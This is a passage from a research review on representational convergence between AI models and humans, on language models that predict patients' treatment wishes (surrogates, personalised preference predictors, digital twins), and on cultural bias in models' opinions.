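If the result is negative, they count it as zero. A real score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for instance, becomes 0.2.

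After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in the score with model size. But the correlation between ability and a measure based on neighbours stayed near 0.85. For each of 1,024 photographs, they found the ten closest photographs in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. By chance, about 1% would match (10 out of 1,023), whatever the length of the vectors.

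Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are. Similarly, a metro map and a street map show the same stations next to each other but at different distances. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast confuses two things, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole set and depends on distances. The researchers therefore tried a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two models' trees share. More capable models agreed more on these links too,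 and the trend weakened only when the researchers also required the distances to match.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that about 88% of the links shared by two trees connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure adds little to the neighbour measure. They also argued that the correction by Gröger and colleagues could itself have removed a real trend in CKA. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, making larger models appear much less like vision models. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models alone. The problem arises when researchers correct the best match among all the layers. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after correction.

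The evidence for agreement on neighbours is thus strong, while agreement on overall geometry remains an open question. But Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that even the overlap in neighbours collapses in much larger collections. Shi and colleagues think this is at least partly because an item's ten nearest neighbours are then much closer to it. Two models might agree that ten photographs of dogs belong together among a thousand assorted photographs, but disagree about which ten are closest among a million, where all the candidates might be brown terriers on grass. Decisions about consent often depend on similarly fine differences, such as whether a patient agreed or merely stopped objecting.

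### Similar representations with different uses

Two systems can also encode a problem in similar ways and then reason about it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of models had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.875 in the layers before a model seemed to settle on its answer, and 0.274 in the later layers.

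The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. If the similarity came from a shared understanding of reality, we would expect the models to be most alike on problems they get right. Information about whether one model would answer correctly also helped slightly to predict whether another would. But when Usama and Chang removed that information from the models' internal states, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed, so the models seemed to make little use of it.

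One of Usama and Chang's checks casts doubt on CKA in general. Untrained models with random settings scored an average of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity apparently comes from how engineers build such models. This weakens their other comparisons and those of the researchers they criticise, because all rely mainly on CKA. Usama and Chang's finding that models' representations are most alike on the problems they fail is somewhat safer, since a count of shared neighbours gave the same result.

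Being able to translate between two systems doesn't show that they have the same concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translating one system's states into another's from matching their individual concepts one to one. They found that training programs to do one well did not reliably make them do the other well. The natural latents theorem guarantees only that a translation exists.

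In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Landau and Keren use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why similarity can't settle what a state represents. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when she sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light". Its activity fits both. Similarly, a hospital's AI system could have a state that becomes active whenever a patient would refuse a treatment, and also whenever her family would complain about it. Finding a matching state in another system, or the same pattern in her daughter's judgements, wouldn't show whether the state represents the patient's refusal or the family's complaints. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system does with the state and what counts as success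 for it. An engineer could look for patients who want a treatment their families would complain about, and see which recommendation the state leads to.

### Human data on both sides of the comparison

AI systems may be alike partly because they learn from the same human record, and researchers also compare them using human material, namely photographs with human captions. Usama and Chang cite earlier work that partly attributes the similarity between models to overlap in their data and tasks. We can therefore infer little from their agreement about a mind that learned from something else. Ramidi and Scharp accept that a common structure exists but reject the conclusion that it belongs to reality at its deepest level. It might instead reflect how human brains process information, or conditions on Earth.

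Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what people have written. Cichy and colleagues recorded how human and macaque brains responded to the same 92 pictures of objects, and found that pictures that produced similar responses in one species tended to do so in the other. Macaques can't read, though they share much of our visual system and live in the same physical world. Kumar and colleagues found that people tend to describe the smells of chemically similar molecules with the same words, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program could predict the descriptions from the chemistry alone, with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. So the world contributes to some human concepts, including some that depend on our sense of smell.

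Concepts of smells and pictured objects, like the concept "cup", depend much less on people than "what she would want" does. To find out what the world contributes to concepts that depend more on people, researchers would need a system that had learned mostly from something other than human text and pictures, such as its own experiments or sensors unlike human senses. If such a system also had to predict people, and formed concepts close to "harm" and "wish" without being given those words, that would be strong evidence that a capable learner forms them whenever it deals with people. Today's language models can't provide this evidence, because they learned from text in which people use both words millions of times.

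### The test that is missing for concepts such as consent

Hardly any of this research concerns harm, consent or what someone would want. The THINGS objects include lions, banjos and cars, and the categories in Shani and colleagues' study include furniture, fruit and birds. Studdiford and colleagues' emotion words are closer to these topics, as are a few of the 180 concepts in the brain scans, such as "great". Wynn and colleagues' 50 actions, which people rated for morality, are the closest, but the set is small. Their study also tested whether human-like similarities help a learner, rather than how human-like the similarities are.

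Researchers could test this directly with situations by writing 200 short descriptions of medical decisions, showing people three at a time, and asking which differs most from the other two in whether the patient consented. Studdiford and colleagues estimated that they needed at least 26,900 choices to map 128 objects in 30 dimensions, based on a formula of roughly items × dimensions × log₂(items). If the situations also needed 30 dimensions, 200 of them would require about 46,000 choices, a small fraction of the number in the THINGS collection. That would take 460 people making 100 choices each.

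For the human baseline, the researchers would need to collect more choices, retest some people a few weeks later, and give the same questions to people from several cultures in their own languages. Some triplets should compare clear consent with clear refusal, and others borderline cases, because the vision models did well on one kind of question and badly on another. The set should also include cases where consent differs from what a system might mistake for it, such as a patient who signs a form she can't read or agrees only after her son raises his voice. Each model would define consent first, so that researchers could see how often a model that defines it well still judges cases badly.

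Researchers could use the same test to compare Yudkowsky's view with its rivals by running it on concepts that depend increasingly on human minds, from physical objects through tools and institutions to "easy to understand" and "what she would want". The 2024 version of his view predicts that models will fall further below the human baseline along this series. Lower raw scores alone wouldn't confirm this, because people probably also agree less with one another about the later concepts. If models stayed equally close to the baseline throughout, that would count against his view for systems that learn from human data.

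## How well AI systems predict what a particular person wants

A system that matched people's judgements about consent in 200 medical cases could still be wrong about what the stroke patient wants. To help her daughter, it has to predict this one woman's wishes, and the natural benchmark is how well the daughter would predict them herself.

### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

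The finding about discussion may be too pessimistic. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers both earlier and later studies and gives a median accuracy of 71%. In one of those studies, from 1997, surrogates did better after listening to patients talk about their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussions between patients and surrogates seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. An ordinary conversation about ventilators might make the daughter more confident but no more accurate.

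Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients differ from one another. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said "yes" would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

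kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so they would agree by chance in about 95.1% of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Patients were more divided on whether they would join an adaptive clinical trial. Surrogates predicted those answers correctly about 49% of the time, and kappa was slightly below zero.

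In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (These scenarios were probably easier than average, and the researchers had to decide how the rule applied to scenarios that gave no percentages.)

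The daughter's knowledge of her mother may still be useful, even though she and the rule score equally. In a survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma. The rule is wrong about everyone who would, while a daughter might know that her mother was one of them. Surrogates may correct some of the rule's mistakes but add about as many of their own.

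Some of those mistakes may reflect moral disagreement rather than failures of prediction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. People who know the answer may still reject the claim. In a survey described in HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026), 5,965 people advised surrogates in invented cases. They recommended life-sustaining treatment 66.3% of the time for patients without dementia who had asked for it in writing, but only 41.0% of the time for patients with dementia who had made the same request.

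### Predicting a patient from her own records

If a crude rule can predict patients' wishes as accurately as relatives can, a better rule might be more accurate. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of people similar in age, religion, education and other traits.

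Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient's autonomy, because her age and insurance status aren't her reasons for wanting anything. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4. Engineers would further train a language model on the patient's emails, her past treatment decisions and, ideally, questionnaires she had answered while well. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be.

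In one example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would want it.

Nobody had built a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it. The nearest published test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used data typical of medical records, and the third also used information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

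This is good evidence that a statistical model can predict a person's answer to one common question better than a spouse can. It is weaker evidence for the P4, because the models learned from other people's answers to that same question and didn't have to interpret anyone's letters. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so a model didn't need to know the individual to do better. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page by a Singapore team developing a P4, reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. But agreement has to be compared with a baseline, and for the clot-dissolving drug, always predicting "yes" would have scored 97.5%.

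*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If the stroke patient wrote in her letters what she thought about ventilators, her daughter could just read them. If she wrote nothing relevant, it is hard to see what a model could learn from them. The P4 would be most useful when the letters contain many small clues that no relative would find or combine. It would also help a patient who has no relatives. The simulations of interviewed people below partly show whether models can combine such clues.

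The main ethical objection is that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes, so following its prediction wouldn't respect her as someone who had reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand those reasons either. If a father told his son last month that he would refuse dialysis, doctors will accept the son's report even if the son doesn't know why. Earp and colleagues add in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that a P4 could cite evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which the patient said she would never want to live unable to communicate.

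The reply is convincing when the patient has stated the wish, since the son is then only passing on his father's decision. It is less convincing when the P4 has inferred a wish the patient never expressed. But relatives often have to infer wishes too, so the objection would also count against many of their decisions. A patient may also dislike the idea of a model reading her emails, and the natural solution is to ask people in advance. According to the 2024 paper, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

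### Being right on average and right about a person

Suppose four patients say how many months on a ventilator they would accept, and three models try to predict their answers.

| | Her own answer | Same guess for everyone | Right spread, wrong people | Right order, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Beth | 2 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 10 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Dora | 12 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
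| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Average error | | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The model that predicts six months for everyone gets the average right but is wrong about every patient. The next model gets the whole range of answers right, so a hospital could use it to plan how many ventilators to buy. But it predicts a year on a ventilator for Ana, who wants no time on one. The last model overestimates the average, but it has the smallest error for individuals and ranks patients correctly by how long they want.

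AI models can predict a group's answers very accurately without data about the individuals in it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that used no interviews or individual training records. On new questions from the kinds of survey it had trained on, its predicted distributions of answers had an error of 0.0449, where 0 is perfect. About 4.5 people in 100 would have to change their answers for the real distribution to match the prediction. A forecaster could use such a system to estimate what share of 70-year-olds would refuse a ventilator, but not whether a particular 70-year-old would.

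Studies of individuals also need more than one measure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes how close a model's answers are to a person's, whether the model correctly ranks people on a given question, and whether it reproduces one person's pattern of answers across questions. A model could reproduce part of the stroke patient's pattern by correctly predicting that she cares more about independence than about living longer, yet fail to predict whether she cares about independence more than other patients do.

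### Simulations of a thousand interviewed people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that language models can predict individuals. The researchers have since revised the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave the model different information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

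| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, compared two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and other survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. A smaller model that had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did somewhat better, at 75.2%.

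The first version of this study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. Earp and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the model's accuracy. The ratio makes any predictor look more accurate than it is. In the revised study, someone who always guessed the most common answer would score 75% on this measure.

The interviews helped by containing the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned studying full-time probably had no supervisor at work. This partly resolves the dilemma about the P4, since the model does draw conclusions that nobody stated. But inferring that a student has no supervisor is much easier than inferring that someone who hated hospitals would refuse a ventilator.

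The interview and survey didn't improve the model's predictions of how participants played five economic games for real money, which involved choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect what they do under particular incentives.

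This matters for the stroke patient because her letters are also an account of herself. They might be enough to predict how she would answer a survey about ventilators, but much less reliable for predicting what she would choose when a doctor was waiting for her decision.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Other researchers have built "digital twins", language models given a large file of information about one person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins matched people's answers 87% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again.

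Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share news stories. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the response scale. Digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers scored 0.748, almost the same as twins given only 14 demographic facts (0.746) and slightly better than a model with no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

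The full twins were better at telling people apart, but still did it poorly. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with those of the people they represented, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how twins can get better at telling people apart without becoming more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might guess 3 for both, while full twins guess 3 and 5. Each guess is still off by one, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

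The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model without personal information than to those of their human counterparts. Critics of the P4 had warned that it might default to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues replied that only testing could show how serious this would be. The twins are not P4s, since most of them received personal information in a prompt rather than through extra training, but they show that the worry is realistic.

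Park and colleagues' revised results are more encouraging on this point. With demographics alone, their simulations agreed with a generic model more often than with the person (75% against 61%). With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the person more often (73% against 64%). The newer model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without finding a clear improvement. Neither study settles the matter, and their questions differed. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also discuss in a long interview, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were unlike anything in the twins' files. Whether someone would want a ventilator is probably closer to those unfamiliar questions if they mentioned it only once.

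Twins also did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and they tended to give that answer. A patient might write that she would never want to be a burden, just because it seemed the proper thing to say, and a twin could easily treat this as her real preference.

### Moral judgements

Early comparisons of AI and human moral judgements mostly used averages. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of how wrong various acts were closely followed people's average ratings. A model can do this without being able to predict any particular person's ratings, just as a guess of six months matched the average of the four patients.

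In Park and colleagues' study, participants and a 2026 model's simulations of them took part in five published experiments, one of which tested how much a person's apparent intentions affect the blame others assign. The model predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects when it had interviews and surveys. But this correlation rests on only five experiments, and the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A system that exaggerated this much might correctly predict that people excuse accidents, but badly overestimate how much a particular family would excuse a nurse's honest mistake.

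### Centaur and the choices people make in experiments

A model can learn how people in general make choices instead of learning about one person in depth. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Centaur* and presented their model as a "foundation model of human cognition". They trained Meta's language model Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments, each described in words.

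*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the AI model Centaur on a task in which people make two choices in a row to earn a reward. Some people plan ahead, while others mostly repeat what earned a reward last time. Centaur's prediction error was 0.51, which means it typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Centaur did the task itself, it also reproduced the human mix of planners and repeaters. But the paper argues that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. If so, it can make the choices a planner would make without planning in the way the psychological theory describes.

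*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur and the human participants weren't doing the same task. In a go/no-go experiment, people have to press a button quickly at some signals and hold back at others. Centaur received a text version of the experiment, without the pictures or the time pressure. The paper suggests giving people the same text. If they then behaved differently, Centaur's success would show that it could predict the results of the original experiment, but not that it worked through the task as people do.

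Such a model could also rely on shortcuts. If people tend to repeat their last choice, a model can predict many choices from past choices alone and ignore the instructions. Researchers can check for this by reversing the instructions, so that the option people had been avoiding becomes the one to choose. A model that understood the task, rather than relying on the habit, would change its prediction.

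Peng and colleagues also tried basing their digital twins on Centaur, which did worse than GPT models. They say the cause could be the older model it was built on or the format of their questions. In any case, training on many people's choices didn't make Centaur good at telling these individuals apart.

### Tests that would separate the concept from surface patterns

Predicting what a person wants is part of sharing the concept "what she would want", because it means sorting cases as she would. But a system can also score well by finding an answer in records about her or by guessing what most people want, and neither requires much grasp of the concept. Researchers can design tests in which these methods fail.

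Researchers could test a system on a question where knowing the majority's view wouldn't help. They could find two women of the same age and background, one who would accept a year on a ventilator and one who would refuse. They would give the system letters written by both women, with no mention of ventilators, and ask which woman would accept. Guessing would be right half the time. The women's daughters could answer the same question to provide a human baseline.

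They could then change the facts. A woman who refuses a ventilator because she dreads being unable to speak might accept one for a week if she would probably speak again afterwards, while a woman who objects to machines for religious reasons might not. A system that had learned only "refuses ventilators" would make the same prediction for both. The situations should be new, because familiar ones may appear in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues' twins tended strongly to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one.

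Predictions about wishes a person hasn't yet formed are harder to test. The system could record its prediction about a treatment she had never considered, and a doctor could then explain the treatment and ask whether she would want it. She should not see the prediction first, because it might persuade her. The doctor should also ask in more than one way, because people can choose one option yet put a higher price on the other. Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are close to losing the capacity to decide, and comparing predictions from earlier data with what they say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that someone who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before.

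A further test would be whether a system can predict how people change their minds. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed their answers to about a fifth of the survey questions after two weeks, without being asked to think them over. Researchers could ask people about a treatment, let them talk to patients who had lived with it, and ask again a month later. The system would have to predict whose answers would change and in which direction, using only the information it had at the start. If it simply repeated people's first answers, it would be wrong about everyone who changed their mind. A system that predicted the changes better than relatives did would have learned something about people's informed preferences as well as their initial answers.

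## Whose concepts and values AI systems reflect

When digital twins answered survey questions, their answers were often closer to a model's default answers than to those of the person they represented, so it matters whose opinions the defaults resemble. If they resemble the opinions of people in Boston more than those of people in Amman, an AI system might predict a stroke patient's wishes better in Boston, even if patients in both cities had left equally informative letters.

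Most research on this question tests AI models with survey questions, which measure opinions rather than concepts. A Jordanian and a Finn can mean the same thing by "divorce" and disagree about when it is justified. A model that gives the Finn's answer by default may still represent the Jordanian's view accurately. If a model tends to give one culture's opinions, that is therefore only indirect evidence that it has that culture's version of a concept.

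### Surveys of older models

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, the model's answers were far more one-sided than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

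*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model was GPT-3.5, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The more a country differed culturally from the US, the less its people's average answers matched the model's, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions and used the answers to place each model on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the researchers told it to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, its average distance from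 that country's position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43. For 29% of countries, naming the country did not improve the match or made it worse.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also produce a caricature. Durmus and colleagues used a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Among Russians, about 31% called it unacceptable, the same share as among Americans, and 42% called it acceptable. When the researchers asked their model how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

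### Newer models

All of these models are now old. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Of the several ways they tried of mentioning a country, telling the model that the user came from there helped it match people's answers least, and asking it to predict how a person from there would answer usually helped most. Asking for a prediction reduced the average gap between the model's answers and people's by 21% for GPT-5.4 but only 6% for Claude. Translating the questions without naming a country still made little difference, and for three of the four models it made the match slightly worse.

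The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because each model apparently gave a single answer to each question, while people's answers vary. If 60% of Jordanians agree with a statement and 40% disagree, even the best single answer will be off by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this can't explain why, after the researchers named a country, the models did better on religion and gender roles than on democracy and trust in institutions, unless people are more divided about democracy and institutions.

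In other recent studies, researchers ask models for advice. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. According to the profile, the host should put it aside and open it later. When the question didn't name the country, three small open models gave advice that fitted the local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points.

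Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, looked at questions closer to the stroke patient's, such as whether to follow one's parents' wishes about a career or a marriage. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice that was more individualist than people's survey answers, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the models' training data.

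The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The study compares advice about an arranged marriage with people's attitudes to divorce, and the two are only loosely related. Two other AI models scored the advice, and their scores correlated at only 0.575. The study's index also rates Japan as more individualist than the US, so the apparent stereotype could come from the index.

### How much the answers depend on the question

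In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether surveys reveal anything stable about a model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same questions in different formats, such as reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore find that a model's answers resemble France's in one format and India's in another.

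They also re-examined a claim by other researchers that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o showed such a ranking when it had four possible answers, each favouring one country over another. When they added a neutral answer, it chose that answer every time. This shows that a forced choice can create a ranking the model wouldn't otherwise express. The model may still be biased, since it may have learned only that the neutral answer is the proper one.

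Instructions to answer like people from a particular country didn't work well either. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. When the researchers optimised the prompt using real survey answers, the ratio was 1.94. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure. Two countries might have average answers of 0.45 and 0.55, while a model that must choose one of four options can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The closest it can get to either average is 0.12, but the averages are only 0.10 apart.

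*GYROval* (2026) warns that the index behind cultural maps of this kind doesn't measure the same thing in every cultural zone. Khan and colleagues found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions barely predicts which countries it resembles overall. GPT-4o's position near Finland, based on ten questions, is therefore no reason to expect it to share Finnish views about ventilators.

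The criticism makes exact distances and rankings of countries unreliable, but the general direction of the lean is probably right. Tao and colleagues found the lean with ten different wordings, though always in English and with the same answer formats. Arif and colleagues found it in written advice, which they compared with descriptions of customs instead of survey answers. They also found that naming the US changed the models' internal states less than naming any other country did, so the models were apparently already treating a question without a country much like a question about the US. Naming a country also has a partial benefit in several kinds of test. Khan and colleagues say that their own results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

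### Knowledge that models have but don't use

A model might lean towards one culture because it never learned another culture's concepts, because it learned them but doesn't use them unless prompted, or because its training combined everyone's ratings into one standard. Each cause would need a different remedy.

There is good evidence that models often contain knowledge that doesn't show up in their answers. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", though most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered correctly. In a smaller model, they made the answers more local by adjusting its internal state, without mentioning a country. An adjustment based on one task, such as choosing a typical name,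 also worked on others, such as choosing a city. This method led to fewer stereotypes than naming the country did. The adjustment adds no facts about names or cities, so the model must already have contained them.

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models adapt to users who don't say where they are from. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from a French shop and later asks what temperature a picture shows. After two such clues, the models could identify the user's country almost perfectly if asked, but they were much less reliable at choosing the units people use there. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the best models. One Llama model still chose the wrong units even when the user named the country, apparently because it didn't associate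 the country with its units.

The hospital's system might similarly infer from the patient's letters that her family makes decisions together, but still advise the daughter as though she were deciding alone. An instruction to consider the family first could be enough to prevent this.

A false claim about a country's customs can undo the benefit of naming the country. In another experiment by Arif and colleagues, the question named the country but also made a false claim, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. Only 16% to 43% of the advice then fitted the real custom, a lower share than when the question didn't mention culture. When the researchers prevented two of the models from using the false sentence, their performance returned to what it had been without it. This is weak evidence that the models already knew the real customs, since a model that can't use a sentence is in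 much the same position as one that never received it. Better evidence is that, after extra training with false claims, the models resisted such claims even about countries the training hadn't covered. Without that training, a system that would otherwise have given a patient's daughter good advice could be misled by a nurse's mistaken note that "in her culture the eldest son decides".

The models seem to lack some knowledge of countries' customs. When Arif and colleagues named the country, the models' advice fitted its customs in only 58% to 75% of cases. When they also stated the correct custom, the figure rose to 93% to 96%. The second test is easy, because stating the custom nearly supplies the answer, but it suggests that the models could follow most of these customs once somebody described them.

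Missing knowledge is harder to tell apart from poor language skills when a model has had little training in a language. In Aya, a small multilingual model, Veselovsky and colleagues found a gap of 68 percentage points between results on English questions that named the country and Bengali questions that didn't. A model that knew Bengali culture well but read Bengali badly would show the same gap.

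### What happens when developers pool ratings

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained on people's ratings of answers leaned towards the opinions of liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans. This could happen because most raters hold such opinions, and pooling their ratings can make the lean stronger.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers to the daughter's question about who should decide. Answer A says to follow the patient's own wishes, and answer B says to reach an agreement within the family. In a group of 750 people, 90% prefer A, while in a group of 250, only 10% do. Overall, 700 of the 1,000 people prefer A. A common method gives every answer a single score, r, and chooses the scores so that

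probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For a 70% probability that A is preferred, A's score has to be about 0.85 higher than B's. A system trained only to maximise the score would always give answer A, although most of the smaller group prefers B. If each group had its own scores, A would be ahead by about 2.2 in the larger group and behind by about 2.2 in the smaller one. To discover this difference, a developer needs to know who gave each rating.

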